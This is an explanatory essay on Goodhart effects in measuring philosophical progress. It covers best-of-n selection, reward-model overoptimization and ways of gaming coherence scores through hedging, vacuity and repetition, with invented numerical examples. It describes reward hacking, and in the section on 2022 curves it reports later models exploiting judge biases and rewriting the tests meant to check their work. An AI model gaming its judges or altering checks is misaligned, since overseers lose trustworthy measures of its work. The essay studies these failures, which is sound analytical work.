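# Goodhart effects on measures of philosophical progress: what happens when AI systems are optimized for them

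## What can be measured when philosophy has no answer key

Philosophers cannot look up the right answers to their questions, so they judge work by signs that usually accompany quality, such as coherence or the approval of experts. Goodhart effects, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, occur when people or machines optimize for such a sign and thereby weaken its link to quality. Economists and educators have long known the problem. AI systems now bring it to philosophy because they can write philosophical prose in bulk and developers can train them to score well on almost any numerical measure.

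Suppose a language model drafts a thousand defences of compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes fix everything they do. An editor has to keep the best one but cannot read them all carefully, and so wants a score to sort them by. The editor cannot score the drafts on whether they reach the right answer. There is no answer key for free will, and even a perfect one could not rank the drafts, because they all reach the same conclusion.

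*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer to check against and no agreed method of settling it, but arguments can still make progress on it. Free will is a standard example. By contrast, toxicologists broadly agree on what would settle whether a certain chemical causes cancer, even though the answer may be hard to find. A grader who marked conclusions about free will right or wrong would first have to pick a conclusion, so the marks would measure agreement with the grader.

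Cooper and colleagues deal with the lack of an answer key by grading arguments instead of conclusions, and they have collected expert ratings of 951 critiques on that basis. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about the greatest total good, is that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that this objection is sound, and that it is nearly irrelevant to a version of the theory limited to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical justification for thinking arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They rely instead on the observation that few of the big debates have ever ended, yet both sides commonly accept the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

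So the editor will have to use a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quality one cares about. A person or model, called the judge, must also supply the score.

### Four proxies

Coherence is the most formal of the commonly used proxies. A view is coherent when its parts do not contradict one another and its principles fit its holder's judgements about particular cases. A contradiction guarantees at least one false claim, so coherence rules out one way of being wrong. Coherence is stronger evidence when no one was aiming for it. If a philosopher forms opinions about punishment and addiction separately, and a single account of free will turns out to fit both, the account probably describes something real about them. However, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* that reflection may make beliefs consistent without correcting wrong starting points.

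Expert approval counts as evidence because people can recognize better philosophy than they can write. As an example, Bentham's Bulldog says many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good, but few could match it. Approval also helps readers who lack the time or knowledge to judge for themselves. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who calls publication in a demanding journal "evidence about evidence", a sign that several experts thought the reasoning worth taking seriously.

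The oldest measure is whether a claim survives objections. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) goes back to an example in Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus proposes that justice is paying one's debts, and Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who lent it to you while sane and wants it back when mad. Cephalus's definition fails at this first objection. If a definition has survived years of attempts to refute it, critics would probably have found any serious flaw by now. How strong this evidence is depends on how good the critics were.

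The last proxy is apparent novelty, which means that a well-read reader has not met the idea before. Restating a known position seldom moves a debate forward, and in an old debate other people made the easy arguments long ago, so an author with an unfamiliar idea has sometimes seen something they missed. This is weak evidence even at best, since an idea can also be unfamiliar because everyone who thought of it dropped it.

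Each of these signs is informative because of how philosophical work is normally produced. Schwitzgebel goes further and holds that an expert's authorship is a reason to take a text seriously even if a language model could have produced the same words. If the work is produced differently, the signs may still be present but no longer be informative.

### Goodhart's law and four mechanisms

In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation, and tried to control it. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart describes this in an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018). It led him to remark, at a conference in Sydney, that any steady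 pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He meant the remark as a throwaway line and based it on only limited observations. The Reserve Bank of Australia dates the conference to July 1975 and identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

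Neither wording explains why optimizing a proxy would weaken or reverse its link to the quality it stands for. This change in the link is called a Goodhart effect, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause it.

The *regressional* mechanism affects every inexact measure, because it requires only measurement error. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the true goal plus random noise. An editor who keeps the top-scoring defence of compatibilism is therefore selecting partly for good argument and partly for whatever the judge overrated, such as a fluent first page. The winner is still likely to be better than a draft picked at random, but probably worse than its score suggests. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, luck accounts on average for half of the winner's lead.

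*Extremal* effects appear when selection reaches cases where nobody has checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Among the theories of free will that philosophers hold, the more coherent ones may well tend to be better. But the most coherent theory anyone could write down could be empty, like "People are free in whatever sense they are free", which contradicts nothing but doesn't explain anything. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly expects an AI system that regulates its conduct by a human concept of honesty to run into fewer strange edge cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

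In the *causal* case, an intervention changes what the proxy depends on. Papers that answer five objections tend to be better than papers that answer none, because their authors spent months thinking about objections. If the editor instructs the model to add five objections and replies to every draft, the presence of objections no longer distinguishes arguments that were tested from those that weren't.

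The *adversarial* mechanism requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a journal announces that it wants new positions, and an author seeking publication coins a name for a slight variant of an old one. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this mechanism with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. They also retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding the snakes.

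The mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. Averaging several judges' scores reduces random noise, but it does much less against an author who has studied all of the judges.

All of this can happen without any intent to deceive. The model may have written all thousand drafts without regard to the judge, and the editor wants to pick the best one, but the winner's score will still overstate its quality. Even the author with the renamed position may sincerely believe it is new.

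### How a proxy comes under pressure

How much the link weakens depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly someone has selected or trained outputs for a high score. The editor uses best-of-n selection, which means producing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes how, in tasks with checkable answers, the score can keep rising as n grows while correctness peaks and then falls. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score through the judge's errors instead of through better work, and here it happens without any change to the model.

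True quality does not always fall as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possibilities: quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. In mathematics or programming, an engineer can often plot this curve and stop near its peak. The editor with the thousand drafts sees only the score, which rises in all four cases.

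People can run best-of-n selection on referees too. The blog post *time for slow philosophy* reports that an AI detector, an imperfect tool, recently marked over 40% of submissions to one philosophy journal as significantly or entirely machine-written. Only 3.2% of the papers with the highest AI scores were invited to revise and resubmit, but at that rate someone who submits a hundred such papers can expect about three invitations, regardless of the papers' quality.

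Reinforcement learning against a judge has a deeper effect because it changes the model itself. The model writes an answer, the judge scores it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the judge's preferences, including its mistakes, influence every answer the model writes, so asking for a new answer doesn't avoid them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes something close to this for philosophy. Human philosophers would grade AI systems for competence, developers would use the grades to improve the systems, and the improved systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan works only as long as each judge can recognize work better than its own, and Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this may stop being true at some level. Later generations could also inherit a mannerism that the first human graders mistook for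 competence.

Repeated revision applies optimization pressure to a single text. Drucker and Mahowald started from short definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." One model produced a counterexample (a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying it), another repaired the definition, and they repeated this for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by a model judge, rose modestly over the first two rounds and then stayed flat. The share of counterexamples that the judge accepted as valid dropped from 48% to 9%. If progress were measured by how seldom objections succeed, the definitions would have seemed to improve almost to the end, though they were mostly getting longer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might improve the definitions further before stalling.

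A whole profession can also optimize a proxy over decades, without anyone computing a score. Referees accept some papers, committees hire the people who wrote them, and students learn to write from the journals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this kind of evolutionary selection, in which each generation develops from what survived the last round. If philosophy works this way, expert approval was under optimization pressure long before any language model wrote a paper.

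### If there is no correct answer

Some philosophers will object that a proxy must track something, and that certain philosophical questions have no correct answer to track. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this worry doesn't apply to every philosophical question, since whether God exists, for instance, does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

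Where the worry does apply, we can still use Carlsmith's own standard, which is that good philosophy is what humans would endorse on reflection, after adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit each other (philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium). He concedes that different people might end up endorsing different things, so anyone who uses the standard has to say whose reflection counts. Goodhart effects are still possible, because a judge may approve a draft on a quick reading and reject it after a week's thought, and a model trained on the quick verdicts will learn to produce such drafts.

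Other kinds of quality do not depend on the final verdict. *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge* gives examples of statements that philosophers can make without settling the question at issue. Some are conditional, such as the claim that if acting freely requires that one could have done otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature, and those fix everything one does, then nobody acts freely. Others record what a theory does well and badly. For example, presentism, the view that only the present exists, suits the way we experience time but has trouble explaining what makes statements about the past true. A draft can get such things right or wrong, so an editor who believes that the free will question has no answer can still reject a defence of compatibilism that misstates the argument it attacks.

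## Estimating how hard a measure is being pushed

An imperfect score that works well for choosing between two drafts can be a bad guide when there are ten thousand. So the editor with the defences of compatibilism needs to know how much selection the winning defence went through, as well as how good the judge is.

### Picking the best of n

A simple model with invented numbers shows what selection does when the judge makes only random errors. The drafts' true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score for each draft is its true quality plus an error that has the same distribution and is unrelated to the quality. The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41.

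The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For 100, 1,000 and 10,000 draws, the figures are 2.51, 3.24 and 3.85. The scores here have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner's expected score is about 2.2, 3.5, 4.6 and 5.4. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of the winner's score is error, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.1, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.7. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that quality's share of the lead equals its share of the total variance. If the judge's error had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the lead would come from quality.

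In this model, generating more drafts never hurts the editor, but the gains shrink. Going from 10 drafts to 100 adds 0.7, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.4.

Now suppose one draft in 1,000 fools the judge, perhaps with an impressive formal proof that assumes its conclusion in the first premise. The judge gives such drafts 10 extra points. Their quality is below average, with a mean of minus 1 and the usual spread.

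| Drafts | Winner's score, ordinary error only | Winner's quality, ordinary error only | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's score, with exploits | Winner's quality, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | almost 100% | 11.1 | 0.1 |

An exploit scores 9 on average (−1 for quality, plus the 10 points), while the best of 10,000 ordinary drafts scores only about 5.4, so an exploit almost always gets the top score when there is one. The chance that n drafts include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 drafts. The expected quality is then about 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.1 × 1, or 1.5. With 1,000 drafts, an ordinary draft gets the top score only 37% of the time, and winning exploits have an average quality of about −0.8, so the expected quality falls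 to 0.3.

With 10,000 drafts there are about ten exploits, and the judge in effect picks the best of them. The exploits have a mean quality of minus 1, and picking the best of ten adds about 1.1, so the expected quality is about 0.1. As the number of drafts grows, the selected draft's score keeps rising, but its expected quality peaks near 100 drafts and is lowest near 3,000, at about minus 0.3. At that point the editor would do better to pick a draft at random.

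### Why the tail matters

Across all drafts, the exploits lower the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.69, so an editor who checked the judge on a few hundred random drafts would probably not notice them. But best-of-n selection depends on the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* calculates that with 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time.

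How much an editor can learn about a draft's quality from a very high score depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how probable very large errors are. An excellent draft or a huge error could produce such a score. If errors follow a bell curve, each further point of error is much less likely than the last, so an excellent draft remains the better explanation. If the tail is heavy, large errors become only slightly rarer as they grow, and as scores rise the editor eventually learns almost nothing about quality from them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes a related statistical fact, that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, usually only one of them is extreme.

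*Whether or Where?* works out the consequences for a quality with an upper limit. With normally distributed error, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the limit. With a heavier, exponential tail it levels off, and with a truly heavy tail it falls back to that of a random draft. It can fall even lower if the judge's errors vary most for bad drafts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds only a very weak effect for normal error, while power-law error, which is heavy-tailed, can make the measure negatively correlated with the goal. That analysis assumes that error and goal are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption, still finds the same behaviour for light-tailed error, and gives a heavy-tailed example in which overoptimization occurs.

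Marking out of ten limits the size of a judge's errors but offers little protection against drafts that exploit them. The ranking alone decides which draft wins, so such a draft needs to score only slightly higher than the best honest one.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how a judge can be reliable at first and fail later without any special exploits. When n, the number of drafts, is small, the top-scoring answer tends to come from whichever group, correct or incorrect, has the higher average score. When n is large, it tends to come from the group with the wider spread. If both groups' scores follow bell curves and the incorrect answers have the lower average but the wider spread, the incorrect ones catch up at roughly n = exp(a²/2b²), where a is the difference in averages and b the difference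 in standard deviations. With invented numbers, a = 1 and b = 0.3 give about 260 drafts, and raising b to 0.5 lowers this to about seven.

Still, average accuracy is a useful warning sign. *Whether or Where?* tested 13 reward models, models trained to predict which answers people prefer, on five tasks with checkable answers. Answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. The reward models' overall accuracy at ranking answers was about as good a predictor of where limiting n would help as a statistic computed from the top scores alone. But each question had only 32 candidate answers, so an exploit as rare as one in 1,000 would hardly have shown up.

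### Measuring the distance from the starting point

Drafts are easy to count when a system selects among them, but training does not discard drafts in the same way. Researchers therefore often describe both selection and training with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new way of producing texts has moved from the original. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the new process to its probability under the old one, averaged over the texts the new process produces. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

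For best-of-n selection, the formula is log n − (n−1)/n. Let u be the share of possible drafts that score lower than a given draft, so that u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a random draft. A draft wins only if the other n−1 all score lower, so the winner's u has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this density is log n + (n−1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n for winners, averaging this logarithm over winners gives the formula. For 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 drafts, the results are about 1.4, 3.6, 5.9 and 8.2 nats.

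The square roots of these values are 1.2, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.9, close to the winner's expected quality in the model without exploits. One reason researchers plot results against the square root of the KL divergence is that ordinary selection then looks like a nearly straight line, so a downturn is easy to see.

However, KL divergence counts every kind of change in a model's outputs. A model that switched from British to American spelling would show a large divergence without scoring any higher with a judge of arguments. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

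### The overoptimization curves of 2022 and later work

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how real quality changes as a model is optimized against an imperfect judge. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized GPT-3-type models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

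They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted a curve to the gain in gold score for each method:

- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α describes the early benefit of optimization and β how fast that benefit wears off, and both have different values for the two methods. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gain began to shrink. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

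Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it, so ten nats does not represent the same amount of pressure in both methods. The methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, which suggests recording how far the proxy score has risen as well as the KL divergence.

These experiments are now dated. Their gold standard was itself a model, so they could not show what happens when human raters approve of answers that do not serve their real aims. Gao and colleagues also thought their models too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the behaviour of later models, which includes exploiting the biases of model judges and rewriting the tests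 meant to check their work.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. In its theory, the amount of preference data limits how much optimization can help. The achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the logarithm is the smaller of the two, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm. In the experiments, the peak gain grew about as slowly as predicted when the data increased from 600 comparisons to 300,000, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root.

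The theory implies that the useful number of drafts grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. This is a problem for philosophy because a judge's training data may include a million comparisons of emails and computer programs but very few that help it assess an argument about free will. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human preferences.

Later work has also shown that the curve need not have a single peak. The theorem behind the four possible curves in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* allows at most one turn, which would make the best n easy to find. But the invented example above has two turns, a peak near 100 and a low point near 3,000. *Whether or Where?* gives a more general rule, under which the curve can turn as many times as average quality does when the drafts are ordered from lowest score to highest.

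### An inventory of pressure

To estimate the optimization pressure on a philosophical text, one has to list every point where someone chose a version because it scored better. Discarded drafts are the easiest to count, if the author keeps a record of them.

Trying several prompts also adds to the selection, which is easy to overlook. If the author tries ten prompts, generates 100 drafts with each and submits the draft with the highest score, the editor may hear only of "100 drafts", but the text is the best of 1,000. In the invented example, expected quality is 1.5 for the best of 100 drafts and 0.3 for the best of 1,000. Choosing a prompt by its average score is no safer if the prompt scores well because it produces exploits.

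Optimization pressure accumulates over rounds of revision. Suppose an author asks for four rewrites, keeps the highest-scoring one, and does this five times. Each round contributes about 0.64 nats, so the total can reach 3.2. Generating 20 texts independently and keeping the best would give only 2.0. Revision can push the text further because each round starts from the previous winner, including any flaw that helped it score well.

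For training, one should record the number of steps, the judge used and the rise in score. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled it. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the judge along the way should help, but with diminishing returns. The group estimates that going from one judge to two in succession helps as much as going from two to four. Most commercial language models have already been through this kind of training before an author uses them, and the author usually cannot find out how much.

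The last item is the person who picks the final version. A careful reader who makes different mistakes from the model judge can catch drafts that exploit the judge's errors. But if the judge was trained on people's quick approval, fluent but empty writing may appeal to both. The reader also sees only the finalists, which are the drafts most likely to have benefited from the judge's errors.

These sources of pressure compound when several stages use the same score. The numbers of alternatives multiply, as with the ten prompts and 100 drafts, and earlier stages change what later ones can choose from. If training against the judge raised the frequency of exploits in the invented example from one in 1,000 to one in ten, an exploit would win about two out of three times even in a best-of-10 selection. The winner would then be slightly worse than an average draft from before the training.

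### Whether anyone can know the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no one can determine in advance where optimization starts to do harm. That point depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Knowing the tail would require expressing the goal mathematically, which they consider impossible for complex human preferences. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimization. Their premise that the goal can't be expressed mathematically is at least as plausible for philosophy, where nobody has a formula for a good argument.

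*Whether or Where?* supports one version of this claim with a proof that no test on a finite set of drafts can rule out a decline at some larger n. A fault that affects only the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so 10,000 drafts can be free of problems even if one in a million contains a disastrous exploit.

But the same result implies that an editor who never chooses among more than 100 drafts has about a one in 10,000 chance of meeting that exploit, and so may not need to worry about it. Only the pressure the editor applies matters, and experts can test a judge at that pressure without a formula for quality, as long as they can recognize bad work when they read it slowly. The editor could run the best-of-100 selection 30 times and have experts read the 30 winners. In the invented example, about one winner in ten is an exploit, so the experts would have a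 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they read 30 random drafts instead, the chance would be 3%.

Existing methods for finding a safe n show how much depends on such readings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that calculates the best n but needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Yano and colleagues avoid using true scores by fitting two bell curves to the judge's scores and assuming the group with the higher average is correct. If this procedure detected the exploits in the invented example, it would mistake them for the good drafts.

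The reply to Maier and colleagues works for an editor with a fixed budget and a known history of selection. It is much weaker for a developer who keeps training, because each round can make new exploits common and leave the last test outdated. It also fails if the experts miss an exploit even when they read slowly. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, and an editor who sets a maximum n does the same on a small scale.

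An editor can also limit pressure without generating fewer drafts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes choosing at random from a trusted set of options instead of taking the one with the highest estimate. In the invented example, the top 1% of 10,000 drafts would contain about 90 good drafts and ten exploits. A random pick from these 100 has an expected quality of about 1.6, compared with 0.1 for the top scorer. But a random pick from the top 0.1% would almost always be an exploit, so the editor still needs a rough idea of how common exploits are. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only modest benefits in experiments with robot-control models from a related method, which picks at random but favors higher-scoring candidates. No single setting worked best for both safety measures under every type of error.

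## Checking a coherent view for hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting

Generating fewer drafts lowers the chance that a bad one wins, but the editor still has to recognize a bad one. Coherence makes this hard, because an author can easily remove a contradiction without thinking further about the problem behind it. The author can weaken the claims until they no longer clash (hedging), delete them or empty them of content (vacuity), or accept whatever awkward consequence follows (bullet-biting).

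### Three cheap repairs and a better one

Suppose one of the drafts on free will contains the following passage. The passage and its rewrites are invented examples.

> People act freely if and only if they can respond to reasons for acting otherwise. They deserve blame for harm they cause if and only if they cause it freely. A driver who was too drunk to respond to any reason deserves blame for running over a pedestrian.

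The first two sentences imply that the driver did not act freely and so deserves no blame, which contradicts the third. A model that has to make the passage coherent could hedge:

> People typically act freely to the extent that they can, in some relevant sense, respond to reasons. Other things being equal, they deserve blame for harm they cause freely. A driver who was too drunk to respond to reasons may still deserve a form of blame for running over a pedestrian.

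The conflict is gone because "typically", "other things being equal" and "may" leave room for any exception. The passage still leans towards some verdicts, so it has a little content, but no single case could refute it. The model could also empty the claims:

> People act freely when they stand in the right relation to their reasons. They deserve blame when they meet the conditions for it. Cases like the drunk driver's show how much depends on the details.

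People who blame the driver and people who excuse him could both sign this. Simply deleting the sentence about the driver would remove the contradiction too, but the remaining two sentences would still imply that he deserves no blame, and fewer readers would notice. A bullet-biting author keeps those two sentences and states the consequence openly:

> A driver who was too drunk to respond to any reason therefore deserves no blame for running over a pedestrian, surprising as that may seem.

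This version has plenty of content. Its weakness is that the author gives no reason to trust the general principle more than the judgement about the driver. A better repair changes the principle:

> People deserve blame for harm if and only if they cause it freely or could have foreseen it as a result of something they did freely. The driver deserves blame because he chose to drink, knowing he would drive home. A driver does not deserve blame if a stranger spiked his drink.

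Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces blame back to an earlier choice. It explains why the driver is to blame and adds a commitment about the spiked drink. It could also be wrong, for instance about someone who became an alcoholic at fifteen, too young to foresee much. A judge that looked only for contradictions would give all four rewrites the same score.

### Why short and weak views win

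Saying less can make a view much more likely to pass a search for contradictions without adding any insight. Suppose a view has 20 commitments, which form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair independently has a 1% chance of conflict. The probability that the whole view is free of conflict is then 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. Cutting it to five commitments leaves ten pairs and raises the probability to 90%. Keeping all 20 but hedging them until each pair has only a 0.1% chance of conflict raises it to 83%.

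Selection has the same effect even if no author is trying to say less. Suppose half of the editor's thousand drafts have 20 commitments and half have five, and the editor keeps only those without conflicts. About 74 of the 20-commitment drafts and 452 of the five-commitment drafts survive, so the share with five commitments rises from 50% to 86%. The editor can avoid this by comparing only drafts with similar numbers of commitments. Enough 20-commitment drafts remain to choose from, since about one in seven has no conflict.

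Checking pairs is also not enough. In the original passage about the driver, any two of the three sentences are consistent, but all three together are contradictory. Twenty commitments contain 1,140 triples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* raises the same difficulty for Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, which in its basic form deals only with relations between two propositions.

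Training on factual questions provides some evidence of this effect. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured precision, the share of an answer's factual claims that an automatic checker could support with search results. In one experiment, they had a small Llama model write ten answers to each question, then trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45% to 56% on average, but the number of supported facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The training also taught the model a new reasoning format, so selecting for precision may not explain the whole drop. But it clearly creates an incentive to say less because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it is much easier to state one correct fact than 50 without a mistake.

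### Content and probability

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) held that the more a theory rules out, the more content it has. He proposed measuring a claim's content as its improbability, 1 − P, where P is the probability that the claim is true before any evidence. Suppose a view makes five independent claims, each with a probability of 0.8. The probability that all five are true is 0.33, so the view's content is 0.67. If the author hedges each claim until its probability is 0.99, the view's probability rises to 0.95 and its content falls to 0.05. A judge that scores views by their probability of being true will prefer the hedged version.

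Popper also showed that evidence can favour the less probable of two claims. Before someone rolls a die, "six will turn up" has a probability of 1/6 and "six will not turn up" has 5/6. If we learn that the number is even, the first rises to 1/3 and the second falls to 2/3. The evidence supports the first claim and counts against the second, but the second is still twice as probable. Popper wrote that a hypothesis may be very probable "simply because it tells us nothing, or very little".

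Popper had in mind scientific theories, which observations can contradict. A view about free will mostly rules out other things, such as verdicts on cases and combinations of further claims. His idea applies to such views well enough, but the numerical probabilities don't. Popper himself argued that pure logic cannot supply these probabilities, and many philosophical claims are necessarily true if they are true at all, so it is unclear what a probability of 0.8 would mean for such a claim. An evaluator can still often rank two versions of a claim by content. If the original implies the hedged version but not the reverse, hedging has removed content.

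Cutting and hedging make a view both more coherent and more probable. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that adding a belief can make a set more coherent but less likely to be true. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, quotes their example of a detective who believes that a Mr Dunnit had a motive for murder and that several credible witnesses saw him do it. But another credible witness reported seeing him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. The beliefs now fit together much better, but the set includes one more that could be false, so they are less likely to all be true.

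Merricks accepts this but thinks it is the wrong test. He cares whether each belief is likely to be true, and the twin makes Dunnit's guilt more probable. He adds that the way to keep a set of beliefs free of falsehood is to believe almost nothing, which is the vacuous author's strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson gave a different reply. They pointed out that the larger set comes with more evidence, and gave an example in which the larger, more coherent set is also more probable once we count all the evidence.

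Both replies depend on the detective having evidence for the twin. A language model under pressure to be coherent can invent the equivalent of a twin, such as a convenient distinction or psychological mechanism that reconciles two claims. Without evidence for it, the addition can only make the view as a whole less probable, and it makes Dunnit's guilt no more likely. So if a view is coherent only because of one claim, the editor should ask whether there is any other reason to believe that claim.

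### A coherence score and how to game it

Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure of coherence in 1999 that a programmer could easily turn into a score:

C = P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ))

The measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were independent. Independent claims therefore score 1, and claims that support one another score above 1. For example, if two claims each have a probability of 0.5 and the probability that both are true is 0.4, they score 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6.

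An author can game this by repeating a single claim. The numerator stays at P(A) while the denominator shrinks with every repetition, so n statements of the same claim score 1/P(A)ⁿ⁻¹. A claim with a probability of 0.5 scores 2 if stated twice, 16 if stated five times and 512 if stated ten times. A language model can easily paraphrase a claim so that the repetitions look like separate points. A program could try to merge the paraphrases, but it would have to decide when two philosophical sentences mean the same thing, which philosophers often dispute.

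A rival measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Repeating a single claim gets the maximum score of 1, and platitudes also score well. Five unrelated claims with a probability of 0.99 each score 0.95 as a set, while five with a probability of 0.5 each score 0.03. Shogenji's measure gives both sets a 1, so it does not reward platitudes in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a proof that adding a claim can never raise the rival score. Deleting a claim can therefore never lower it, so cutting is always the safe choice for an author who is unsure about a claim.

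A better formula for coherence would not completely solve the problem. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no coherence measure can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even if the claims come from independent sources that are each somewhat credible. Coherence is still some evidence of truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, more coherent sets were usually also more probable, for almost all the established measures. But an author who optimizes the score is looking for the exceptions, which are more coherent without being more probable. The sentences of a single draft also aren't independent sources, because a model generates each one based on the earlier ones. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence, as it is when witnesses have coordinated their stories.

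### When a bullet is worth biting

Refusing ever to accept an odd consequence has its own drawback. *Biting Bullets*, a blog post on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, compares this refusal to overfitting in statistics. A biologist with 100 measurements of plant growth can fit them perfectly with a formula that has 100 adjustable numbers, but the formula will predict the next plant badly because it has also fitted the measurement errors. Similarly, a theory of free will flexible enough to fit any judgement explains none of them. Williamson himself holds that an exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, although nobody can know it. Most people find this incredible, but he argues that anyone who denies it must either revise classical logic or restrict its use. Philosophers still disagree about whether that is worse than accepting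 an exact number.

Some odd consequences are now generally accepted. In 1638 Galileo noted that every whole number has one square, so there seem to be as many squares as whole numbers, although most whole numbers are not squares. He concluded that words like "more" and "equal" do not apply to infinite collections. From the 1870s Georg Cantor instead accepted that part of an infinite collection can be as large as the whole, and mathematicians now take this for granted.

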